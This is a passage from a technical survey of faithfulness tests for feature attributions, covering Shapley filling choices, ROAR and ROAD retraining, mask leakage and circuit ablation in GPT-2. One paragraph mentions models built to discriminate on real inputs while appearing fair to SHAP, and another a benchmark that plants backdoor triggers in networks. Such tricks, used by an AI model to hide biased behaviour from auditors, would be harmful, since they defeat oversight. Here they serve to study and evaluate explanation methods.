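| Only $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The third row makes the difference. If the tester knows only that $x_2$ is 1, conditional filling infers that $x_1$ must be 1 as well. The Shapley value of the unused feature is then

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25,$$

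and the feature that the model does use also gets 0.25. Marginal filling gives them 0 and 0.5. It gets there by creating impossible cases, however. With $x_1$ fixed at 1, it draws a 0 for $x_2$ half of the time, although the two features never differ in the data.

A plain removal test, which removes one feature at a time, does even worse under conditional filling. If the tester removes $x_1$, the filling procedure restores its value from its twin, $x_2$, and the output stays at 1. Removing $x_2$ has no effect either, so neither feature appears to matter, just as neither "superb" nor "brilliant" appeared to matter in the review. But the model could use either word in the review, whereas here it uses only one of the features and the filling procedure supplies the missing value.

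Janzing and colleagues base their case on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which distinguishes observing a value from setting it. Observing that one of two correlated inputs is 1 gives information about the other, but setting it to 1 does not, because this changes only what the program receives. They treat the numbers fed into the program, rather than the real-world properties those numbers record, as the causes of its output. A tester can change one number without changing the others, however closely the properties are related. When one input is set this way, the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, so the correct average is the marginal one. They warn against attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

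Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional filling. They object that training does not control a network's outputs on impossible cases, and that marginal filling builds these outputs into the explanation. In the twins example, the model $g(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2$ agrees with $f$ on every case that occurs, because the features are always equal. When both features are 1, marginal filling gives them scores of 1 and −0.5 under $g$, but 0.5 and 0 under $f$. Conditional filling gives each feature 0.25 in both models. Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the two models are indistinguishable on real data. A defender of marginal filling could answer that $g$ does use the second feature, and that a faithful explanation should show this.

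More is at stake when a feature is legally sensitive, such as sex. If another column of a table reveals a person's sex, a developer can replace every use of the sex column in a model with a calculation from that other column. The new model makes the same decisions but never uses the sex column, so marginal filling gives sex a score of zero. Frye and colleagues tested this on census data with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained the network further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The new version made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data. Marginal filling gave sex a score of zero in the new version, while conditional filling explained both versions similarly.

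Frye and colleagues also built an artificial test with a known answer. Each case has 20 features, which normally all give a noisy reading of the same hidden switch, set to 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features show the opposite setting. A program trained to spot these outliers did so with perfect accuracy, and Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong even when there was hardly any noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional filling was wrong far less often. Marginal filling failed because it mixed kept values from one setting of the switch with drawn values from the other, which created new outliers. The setup gave conditional filling an advantage, because Frye and colleagues had designed the data and could draw from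 the exact conditional distribution, which testers can rarely do.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional filling depends on what the explanation is for. Its example is a simple model trained to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal filling gave body mass index no importance, but conditional filling gave it some because it correlates with the other features. Such a result might help a researcher looking for hidden discrimination, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan, since changing an unused feature does not change the decision.

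They then ran one experiment for each purpose. In the first, they ranked the features of loan applicants and set the top ten to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from marginal filling. This is almost true by definition for their linear model, where the marginal score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i).$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ is its average, so the formula gives exactly the change in the model's output when the tester replaces $x_i$ with the average. The result is little evidence of which ranking would score best on a test with a different replacement value.

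The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model trained on this data tended to use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to the ones the model ignored. The aim here was to learn about the biology rather than the model.

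Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. In their example against marginal filling, a model has a feature computed from two others, $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. If $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is 3, $x_3$ must be 6, but marginal filling almost always draws another value. They point out that people can exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real cases but behave fairly on the mixed ones that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations hide the discrimination.

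Kumar and colleagues object to conditional filling because calculating it exactly requires a different distribution for every set of features, and because the results depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model has features A and B. Adding B alone raises the output by 0.6, and adding it after A raises the output by 0.3, so B's Shapley value is 0.45. If the analyst also lists an exact copy of B, the original and the copy together get 0.50, even though the model's behaviour has not changed. The total rises because at least one of the two now comes before A in two-thirds of all orders instead of half, which gives the 0.6 increase more weight.

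Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional filling. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends marginal filling for debugging and finding mechanisms, and conditional filling for measuring how well a feature predicts the outcome. It also mentions a compromise that computes the marginal quantity but uses only realistic combinations of feature values.

If faithfulness means reflecting what the model computes, marginal filling is better in principle, because it never credits a feature that the model ignores. But when features are strongly related, as neighbouring pixels and words are, it may mostly measure how the model handles nonsensical inputs. Conditional filling makes the inputs look natural but restores much of the removed information. If a dog's ear is removed from an image, a generative model will probably fill in another ear, and the classifier's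 score will hardly change even if the classifier relied on the original one. The result also depends on how well the generative model fills in the image.

### How much damage the gap does

Jain and colleagues (2022) call the distortion that stand-ins for missing regions cause in image classifiers "missingness bias". Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, give figures that help estimate its size. They further trained ImageNet-trained networks on images in which one random square was sometimes missing. Before and after this training, they measured accuracy on complete images and on images without the squares whose removal did the most harm.

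| Network | Complete images, before | Complete images, after | Square missing, before | Square missing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 70.6% | 30.8% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.9% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 75.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |

With the square missing, ResNet-50 dropped 34 percentage points before the extra training and 23 after it. If the training only made gaps familiar, about a third of the original drop came from the gap being unfamiliar. The share was smaller for ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image in patches, and for the B-cos network, which is designed to be easier to explain. Differences of this size could distort comparisons between networks.

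Training with missing squares may also have led the networks to use evidence from more parts of the image, which would make each square less important. Accuracy figures cannot separate this effect from greater familiarity with gaps, so a third is better read as an upper estimate of the familiarity effect for ResNet-50. Most of the drop remained in every network, so losing the most damaging square apparently does remove evidence that the networks need, even after training with gaps.

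### Training one model to accept gaps

Hesse and colleagues used the extra training to build a test of attribution maps, the in-domain single-deletion score. The tester divides each image into equal squares, 16 in the basic version. In half of the training images, the tester fills one random square with the average colour, and the other half stay complete so that the network trains on both kinds. For each test image, the tester removes each square in turn, restoring the previous one, and records how far the output for the correct class falls. The tester also adds up the map's scores within each square. The final score is the rank correlation between these sums and the falls in output, averaged over all test images.

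Suppose an image has four squares, and a map gives them totals of 5, 3, 2 and 1. If removing them lowers the output by 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the map has the second and third squares in the wrong order, and the rank correlation is 0.8. Because only the order counts, a network with larger outputs gains no advantage, which makes comparisons between networks safer than with the AOPC.

The preparation does not depend on any attribution map, so the same network can be used to test all of them. Some other methods retrain the network for each explanation. The position of the missing square is random, so it reveals nothing about the class. Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods this way and found that maps with positive and negative scores often did better than the same maps with the signs removed, contrary to earlier work.

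Training matches testing only for single squares, because training never removes two at once. The test therefore cannot detect pairs of squares that can replace each other, and it ignores the order of pixels within a square. Hesse and colleagues report that using 64 squares instead of 16 gave similar rankings of the methods.

Hase and colleagues also prepare text classifiers for missing words by masking words during training, and F-Fidelity, a testing framework from 2025, prepares one model for missing features. With all these approaches, the prepared model may differ from the one the tester wanted to explain.

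In the example of the identical twins, the original model uses only $x_1$. During preparation, the tester sometimes blanks out $x_1$. The model can then answer correctly only by using $x_2$, so it learns to fall back on $x_2$. When the tester later removes $x_1$, the output stays correct, which suggests that $x_1$ was unnecessary. That is true of the prepared model but not of the original, which had no other source for its answer. The result is the same as with conditional filling because, as Covert and colleagues explain, a model trained with gaps to predict a class learns to approximate the probability of the class given only the remaining features.

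Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their preparation could alter a network's behaviour, but they say it had almost no negative effect on accuracy or on the features the networks had learned. Across the ten networks they list, accuracy on complete images changed by between −0.67 and +1.31 percentage points. However, accuracy is weak evidence about whether a network's behaviour has changed. In the example of the twins, the model is always right both before and after the preparation, even though it has learned a new way to find the answer.

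### Gaps as a condition of validity

One way around the objection is to train a model on inputs with gaps from the start and explain that model, so that there is no separate original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, has been replaced by a mask. Masked words are therefore ordinary inputs for it. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with the mask and records how much the output token's logit drops.

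Madsen and colleagues turn this practice into a general condition. They define an attribution as faithful, relative to a stated set of interventions, if it meets two requirements. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict how the interventions change the output, within a chosen margin of error. The second, validity, is that the interventions produce only states that occurred in the model's training or that its developers explicitly prepared it for. A removal that produces any other state does not count, because its effect may only reflect how the model extrapolates.

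Under this rule, covering pixels with a grey square gives no reliable evidence about a network trained only on complete photographs. Madsen and colleagues say the same of the zeros, random tokens and arbitrary masks that SHAP and similar methods commonly use. They extend the rule to changes inside their model, where an altered variable must stay within its observed range or within values sampled in training.

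Agreement is automatic in Steerling-8B when a single word is removed, because the word's score is defined as the drop that its removal causes. Agreement can fail only if the set of interventions includes removing several words together. In the review with "superb" and "brilliant", each word may get a score of zero although removing both changes the verdict. Adding up the scores would then predict no change, and the attribution would fail on agreement even though both masked versions were in-distribution for the model. Meeting the validity condition therefore removes the off-distribution problem, but scores from removing one word at a time can still miss the joint effect of several words.

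The condition comes from the developers of a model designed to satisfy it, and it does not specify how often a state must occur in training to count as supported. Adopting it also has drawbacks. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. The condition does not help with an existing model that was never trained with gaps. The tester can only prepare a modified copy, which may work differently, or accept a removal that the original was never trained to handle.

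## Retraining the model after removal

A tester can train a new model on data that already contains gaps, so that gaps are familiar inputs when the model is tested. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) based a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") on this idea in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that no replacement value is inherently neutral. A network treats a grey patch as uninformative only if it has learned to do so from training images with grey patches.

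### The ROAR procedure

For one attribution method and one removal percentage $t$, the tester does the following:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set.
3. In each image, replace the $t$ percent of pixels with the highest scores with the average value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new classifier of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
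5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A lower accuracy is better because it means the new classifier could not find the removed information elsewhere in the images. The result is a score for the attribution method over a whole dataset, so it does not show whether the map for any one image is right.

Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs from ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels at five levels of removal, from 10% to 90%. They also reversed the test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. This made 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each because training from different random starts gives slightly different results.

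When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, the accuracy of the original ImageNet network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the class was therefore still in the images, but the original network could not use it. Retraining helped much more here than in the experiment by Hesse and colleagues, where training on images with gaps recovered only about a third of the accuracy ResNet-50 had lost. They removed one whole square, whereas here a tenth of the pixels remained, scattered over the entire image.

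### A toy test with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data. Each case has 16 features, and its label depends only on whether a hidden number $z$ is positive. The features are

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers, $\eta$ is a random value shared by all the features of a case, and $\epsilon$ adds a little more noise. Only the first four numbers in $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features depend on $z$.

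One experiment used a linear model and data with 16 features, 12 of them (75%) uninformative. Features were removed in the correct order, with the most informative first, in random order, and in the reverse of the correct order. Without retraining, removing features in the reversed order quickly lowered accuracy, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all the uninformative features were gone, and then it dropped.

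Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining is necessary, but their formula allows another reading. In the four informative features, the shared noise $\eta$ is about ten times as strong as the signal. The other 12 features contain $\eta$ without the signal, so a model can use them to estimate the noise and subtract it. A linear model fitted to all 16 features will generally do this, and so it depends on the features that Hooker and colleagues call uninformative. A model retrained without those 12 features can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. ROAR correctly shows that the 12 features aren't needed to predict the label, but this doesn't mean the original model ignored them.

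### Which methods beat a random ranking

A random control shows how much accuracy falls when the ranking contains no information about the network or the image. Hooker and colleagues added a second control, an edge detector called the Sobel filter. They expected any useful attribution method to beat both.

The experiments covered three basic methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Guided Backprop computes a modified gradient that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. The experiments also combined each method with three ways of aggregating the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad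 computes how much the scores vary between copies.

The table shows the accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. The last two rows use plain gradients as the underlying method.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
| Sobel filter | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% | 66.75% |
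| Integrated Gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 59.76% | 75.69% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% | 10.41% |

All three basic methods did worse than random removal, although they had seemed to work well without retraining. There were minor exceptions at low levels of removal. On Birdsnap, for example, Guided Backprop beat random removal when 10% of the pixels were removed (58.47% against 60.11%). SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random removal by a wide margin on every dataset.

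Ordinary SmoothGrad produced the strangest result. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels it ranked highest in Food-101, retrained networks still reached 83.14% accuracy, nearly as high as on complete photographs. When they kept only the top 10%, retrained networks reached 83.30%. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths were about equally useful for recognising the dish.

One reason is that many attribution maps contain negative scores. If the tester removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest, the most negative ones go last, even though they may strongly affect the prediction. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores, which ranks pixels by the absolute size of their scores, made the basic methods slightly better than random. This small gain does not account for the much larger success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which they did not explain.

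In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) show how pixels with negative scores can become more informative during the test. Suppose round headlights appear in 100 photographs of cars and 60 photographs of trucks. Headlights are then evidence for "car", so they get positive scores in the car photographs and negative scores in the truck photographs. The tester removes them from the cars and leaves them on the trucks. Before the removal, 37.5% of the photographs with headlights showed trucks. Afterwards all of them do, so the new network can use headlights as a perfect sign of a truck.

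They reproduced the poor results of the basic methods on three smaller datasets, where plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal. In an example with Integrated Gradients, however, removing pixels by the absolute size of their scores brought the accuracy 6% below that of random removal. A result worse than random can therefore come from how the tester treats negative scores rather than from an error in the map.

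Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top pixels and remove the rest. Hooker and colleagues had also tried this, but found that it separated the methods less clearly and changed which ones did best. When they kept 10% of the pixels in ImageNet images, the plain gradient gave an accuracy of 67.63%, random selection 63.60% and SmoothGrad-Squared 63.25%. Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranked highest greatly reduced accuracy, but keeping only those pixels was no more useful than keeping randomly chosen ones.

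In the smaller tests by Cai and colleagues, Integrated Gradients always came first when they kept the top pixels. They count this in favour of their test because theory had led them to expect that result. But if agreement with the theory is a reason to trust the test, the test provides little independent support for the theory. On SwinT, an image transformer, Integrated Gradients was barely distinguishable from random.

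### How the shape of a mask reveals the class

Retraining creates another difficulty, because the new network can learn from the position of the gaps. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map highlights the object, so the tester removes it. The new network can still get the right answer from the side the gap is on, so its accuracy stays high and the test gives the good map a bad score.

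They describe the effect with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and $x'$ the image after the tester has filled the gaps. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The tester wants to know $I(C; x' \mid M)$, the information about the class in the image once the mask is known. The mask's own information about the class, $I(C; M)$, distorts the result unless it is cancelled by $I(C; M \mid x')$, the information the mask adds once the filled image is known. If every gap has the same obvious colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the image, so $I(C; M \mid x')$ is zero and the distortion remains.

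To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, made from CIFAR-10 images, where guessing is 10% accurate. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for complete images. A small network could also identify almost perfectly which pixels the tester had filled with the average colour. *F-Fidelity* (2024) gives the same kind of leak as a reason to prepare a model with random masks instead.

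Random masks do not depend on the image, so they contain no information about its class. This puts attribution methods at a disadvantage against the random control, since a map that follows the object closely may leave an outline that identifies the class. The leak cannot be equally serious for every method. With 90% of the pixels removed by SmoothGrad-Squared, Hooker's networks classified only 8.34% of Food-101 images correctly, so they evidently got little help from the outlines.

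### Hiding the gaps with ROAD

Rong and colleagues wanted a replacement that would make the mask hard to detect. Their method, noisy linear imputation, estimates a missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

If the direct neighbours have brightness values of 100, 100, 120 and 120, and the diagonal ones 90, 110, 110 and 130, the missing pixel gets 73.3 from the direct neighbours and 36.7 from the diagonal ones, for a total of 110. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on one another, so the tester solves them together. The tester then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

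Noisy linear imputation also made the images less unfamiliar to the original network. When the top 10% of pixels according to SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients were replaced with the average colour, the original CIFAR-10 network classified 44% of the images correctly and a retrained network 75%. With noisy linear imputation, the figures were 68% and 70%. At 50% removal, however, the two networks' accuracy still differed by 22 percentage points, so imputation did not solve the off-distribution problem for heavily damaged images.

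Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test. The table gives the rank correlations between the results.

| Versions compared | CIFAR-10, average colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, average colour | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
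| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

On both datasets, the new filling made the rankings with and without retraining similar. Rong and colleagues concluded that testers can skip retraining, and they called their test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

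Rong and colleagues have weaker evidence that ROAD makes the order of removal matter less. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was large, but on Food-101 the agreement without retraining, which is how ROAD works, fell from 0.32 to −0.03. They point out that the methods' curves on Food-101 lie close together, so small differences can change the ranking. They also note that removing the most and the least important pixels may test different qualities of a map, in which case perfect agreement would not be desirable.

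They also tried a generative model, which made the mask even harder to detect. But the model could add details that were not in the photograph, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and it worked badly when many pixels were missing. Like other realistic fillings, noisy linear imputation restores some of the removed information. Two versions of a test may also agree because they share a bias.

### The advantage of blurred maps

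Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that processing a piece of data cannot add information about where the data came from. A blurred photograph of a number plate, for instance, cannot contain more information about the number than the sharp original. Let $X$ be an image, $A$ its attribution map, and $Z$ the model together with the attribution method. If someone turns $A$ into a new map $\tilde{A}$ without consulting the model or the data, then

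$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X).$$

Song and colleagues prove that such a change can nevertheless improve the ROAR score. Their example has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct label is $X_1$. The variable $Z$ is 1 or 2 and determines which feature the map marks as important. The tester removes the higher-scoring feature by replacing it with 0.

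| Case | Map | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| $Z = 1$ | (2, 1) | $(0, X_2)$ |
| $Z = 2$ | (1, 2) | $(X_1, 0)$ |
| Either, after processing | (3, 2.9) | $(0, X_2)$ |

The processing step replaces the first score with the sum of both scores, and the second with the same sum minus 0.1. The sum is always 3, so the new map is always (3, 2.9) and contains no information about $Z$. But the tester now always removes $X_1$, the only feature that reveals the label. If both values of $Z$ are equally common, the best possible classifier is 75% accurate with the original maps and 50% accurate with the processed ones. ROAR therefore gives a better score to a map that is the same for every model.

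The problem appears when $Z = 2$. If the model relies on $X_2$, a faithful map has to mark $X_2$, even though that feature is useless for predicting the label. The tester removes it, the new classifier learns from $X_1$, and the faithful map gets a bad score. But the example shows only that uninformative processing *can* improve the score. A rule that always put $X_2$ first would be just as uninformative and would get the worst possible score.

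Song and colleagues first compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total size. Neither used information about the model. The accuracy after retraining was as follows.

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
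| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Removing a rectangle can hide the whole bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves nearby ones that show much the same thing. In Wang and Wang's test without retraining, removing scattered dots at first did more damage than removing connected patches, but a retrained network can learn to compensate for them. Song and colleagues did not quite follow the original ROAR procedure, because they started their CUB-200 networks from weights already trained on complete ImageNet photographs. Training from scratch might give a different gap.

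They then applied two simple filters to attribution maps. A Gaussian filter blurs the map, and a max-pooling filter gives each pixel the highest score in its immediate surroundings. They tested nine maps, including some controls, on three datasets at three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons per filter. The max-pooling filter improved the average ROAR score in 74 of the 81 comparisons, and the Gaussian filter in 76. For ROAD, the numbers were 76 and 78, respectively. Many of the differences were small, and comparisons that share a dataset are not independent, but the direction was very consistent. Grad-CAM was the exception, probably because its maps are already coarse.

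The unprocessed maps showed the same pattern. Song and colleagues measured each map's total variation, which is how much its scores change from one pixel to the next. Smooth maps have low total variation. A straight line relating total variation to final ROAR accuracy accounted for 82 to 95% of the differences between methods, depending on the dataset and the level of removal.

By the data processing inequality, blurring cannot add information to a map, but it may reduce random errors and so improve the ranking of the map's regions. Similarly, the average of ten slightly different thermometer readings contains no more information than the ten readings together, but it is usually a better estimate than any one of them. Song and colleagues conclude only that a better ROAR score is not in itself evidence that a map contains more information about the model. The rectangles support this conclusion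 more directly than the blurred maps do, because the rectangles have no connection to the model that could explain their success.

Their result may also help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did best in the original ROAR study. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. A good map would be expected to remove the object, but some of the advantage may come from removing any connected area. Scattered pixels are therefore too weak a control for maps with large connected patches. Random patches of similar size would show how much of the score comes from shape. Song and colleagues also recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR results.

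### Information in the data or use by the model

ROAR measures how much information about the class a new network of the same design can still find in the data after the removal. This is evidence about the original model only if that model relied on the same information. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR to test its own attribution method, likewise describes the test as indicating the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular model.

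Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the maps. They argue that the test is still meaningful because, if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative or the same information exists elsewhere in the image. They test several levels of removal, hoping to see accuracy fall suddenly once the last copy of the information is gone.

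This helps detect redundancy, but it doesn't show which copy the model used. In the example of the identical twins, the original model uses only $x_1$, but a retrained model uses $x_2$ once $x_1$ is gone. A correct map that puts $x_1$ first and a wrong one that puts $x_2$ first therefore produce the same ROAR curve. A deletion test without retraining can distinguish the two maps, because removing $x_2$ has no effect on the original model.

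A model may also fail to learn some of the useful information in its data. Suppose all photographs of one class have a faint watermark that the original network never learned to use. A faithful map gives the watermark no importance, so the watermark stays in the image while the tester removes everything the network did use. The new network may then learn to use the watermark and reach high accuracy, which makes the faithful map look poor. Cai and colleagues trace many of ROAR's surprising results to this mismatch between what a model has learned and what the data contains.

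Hooker and colleagues warn that the problem is especially serious for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a simple rule that can use either of two features. Random rankings can then appear to beat the best possible one. They suggest recomputing the importance scores after every round of retraining, though they considered this unnecessary for deep networks and too computationally demanding at their scale. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) applied this approach to text as Recursive ROAR. It was practical for a small network and for RoBERTa-base, a language model of modest size, but not with SHAP, which takes too long to compute for every text. Recomputing the scores accounts for redundancy, but each new ranking describes a newly trained model. Recomputing can also leak the answer, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) suggests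 that this leakage is why Recursive ROAR curves tend to go up and down.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, propose planting a known answer in the network, to avoid having to either test a model on unfamiliar inputs or retrain it and test a different model. They train a network to give a chosen output whenever a small trigger pattern appears in the image, so a correct attribution map for that output must highlight the trigger. A method that finds planted triggers may still fail on the more complicated evidence that networks normally use.

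*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the change in the data. This helps show which parts of the images contain information about the class. It is less useful to an auditor who has to explain the decisions of one existing model, because retraining replaces that model with a new one.

As a compromise, Cai and colleagues keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain only the last layer of the original network, freezing the rest. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The frozen layers cannot learn to detect a watermark that they previously missed, so the result depends more closely on the original model. But those layers were never trained on images with most of the pixels missing, and retraining the last layer can correct only part of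 the resulting error.

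## How a circuit is tested by ablation

Researchers who study circuits want to explain one existing model, so they keep its weights and overwrite some of its activations while it runs, rather than retrain it. The units they overwrite vary in size. Miller and colleagues record that Vig and colleagues replaced the activations of attention heads and neurons in a 2020 study of gender bias, and that Meng and colleagues replaced those of whole layers in a 2022 study of how models recall facts. Later studies intervened on single connections.

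Components are easier to remove than pixels in one way. The tester can replace a head's output with one recorded on a slightly different prompt, so the replacement is at least a value the head really produces. Components are harder to remove in another way, because overwriting an early head's output changes the inputs to later components, which may then compute something else, whereas painting one pixel grey leaves the other pixels unchanged.

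### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, "Mary". The subject, "John", occurs twice. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task partly because a one-word answer is easy to score, reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own run.

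A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and writing down the other. According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit does much the same with three main groups of attention heads. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that this name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry the signal to the last word of the prompt, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

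Four smaller groups complete the circuit. Previous token heads and induction heads supply the position of the repeated name in another way. Backup name mover heads copy the answer if the main name movers are missing. Negative name mover heads make the correct name less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Each of the 26 heads belongs to the circuit only at particular positions in the text, and these pairings make up 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a position.

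Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the final logits. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each step they replaced the signal along one route with the signal from another prompt and measured the change in the logit difference. They call this technique path patching.

### A faithfulness test step by step

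The test needs a second set of prompts, called ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names. An example is "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so there is no right answer. The tester then does the following:

1. Run the full model on the ordinary ("clean") prompts and record the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name. Call it $F(M)$.
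2. Run the model on ABC prompts. For each head and each position, average the head's output over prompts from the same template.
3. Run the clean prompts again, but overwrite every head outside the circuit with its average. This is mean ablation. Heads in the circuit keep their own output only at the positions where the circuit includes them.
4. Record the new average logit difference, $F(C)$.

The result is the logit difference recovered:

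$$\text{recovered} = 100\% \times \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}.$$

For the indirect-object circuit, $F(M)$ was 3.56 and $F(C)$ was 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's difference. A difference of 3.10 makes the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one. A percentage above 100 would mean that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative percentage would mean that it gives the wrong name the higher probability.

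The choice of ABC prompts affects what the test removes. In every clean prompt, one name occurs twice. If the tester averaged over clean prompts, the overwritten heads would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which would help the circuit. Averages over ABC prompts lose that information but keep whatever all the prompts of a template share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name comes next. The test therefore shows how well the circuit chooses between the names once the model is set to produce one, but not how the model determines that a name comes next.

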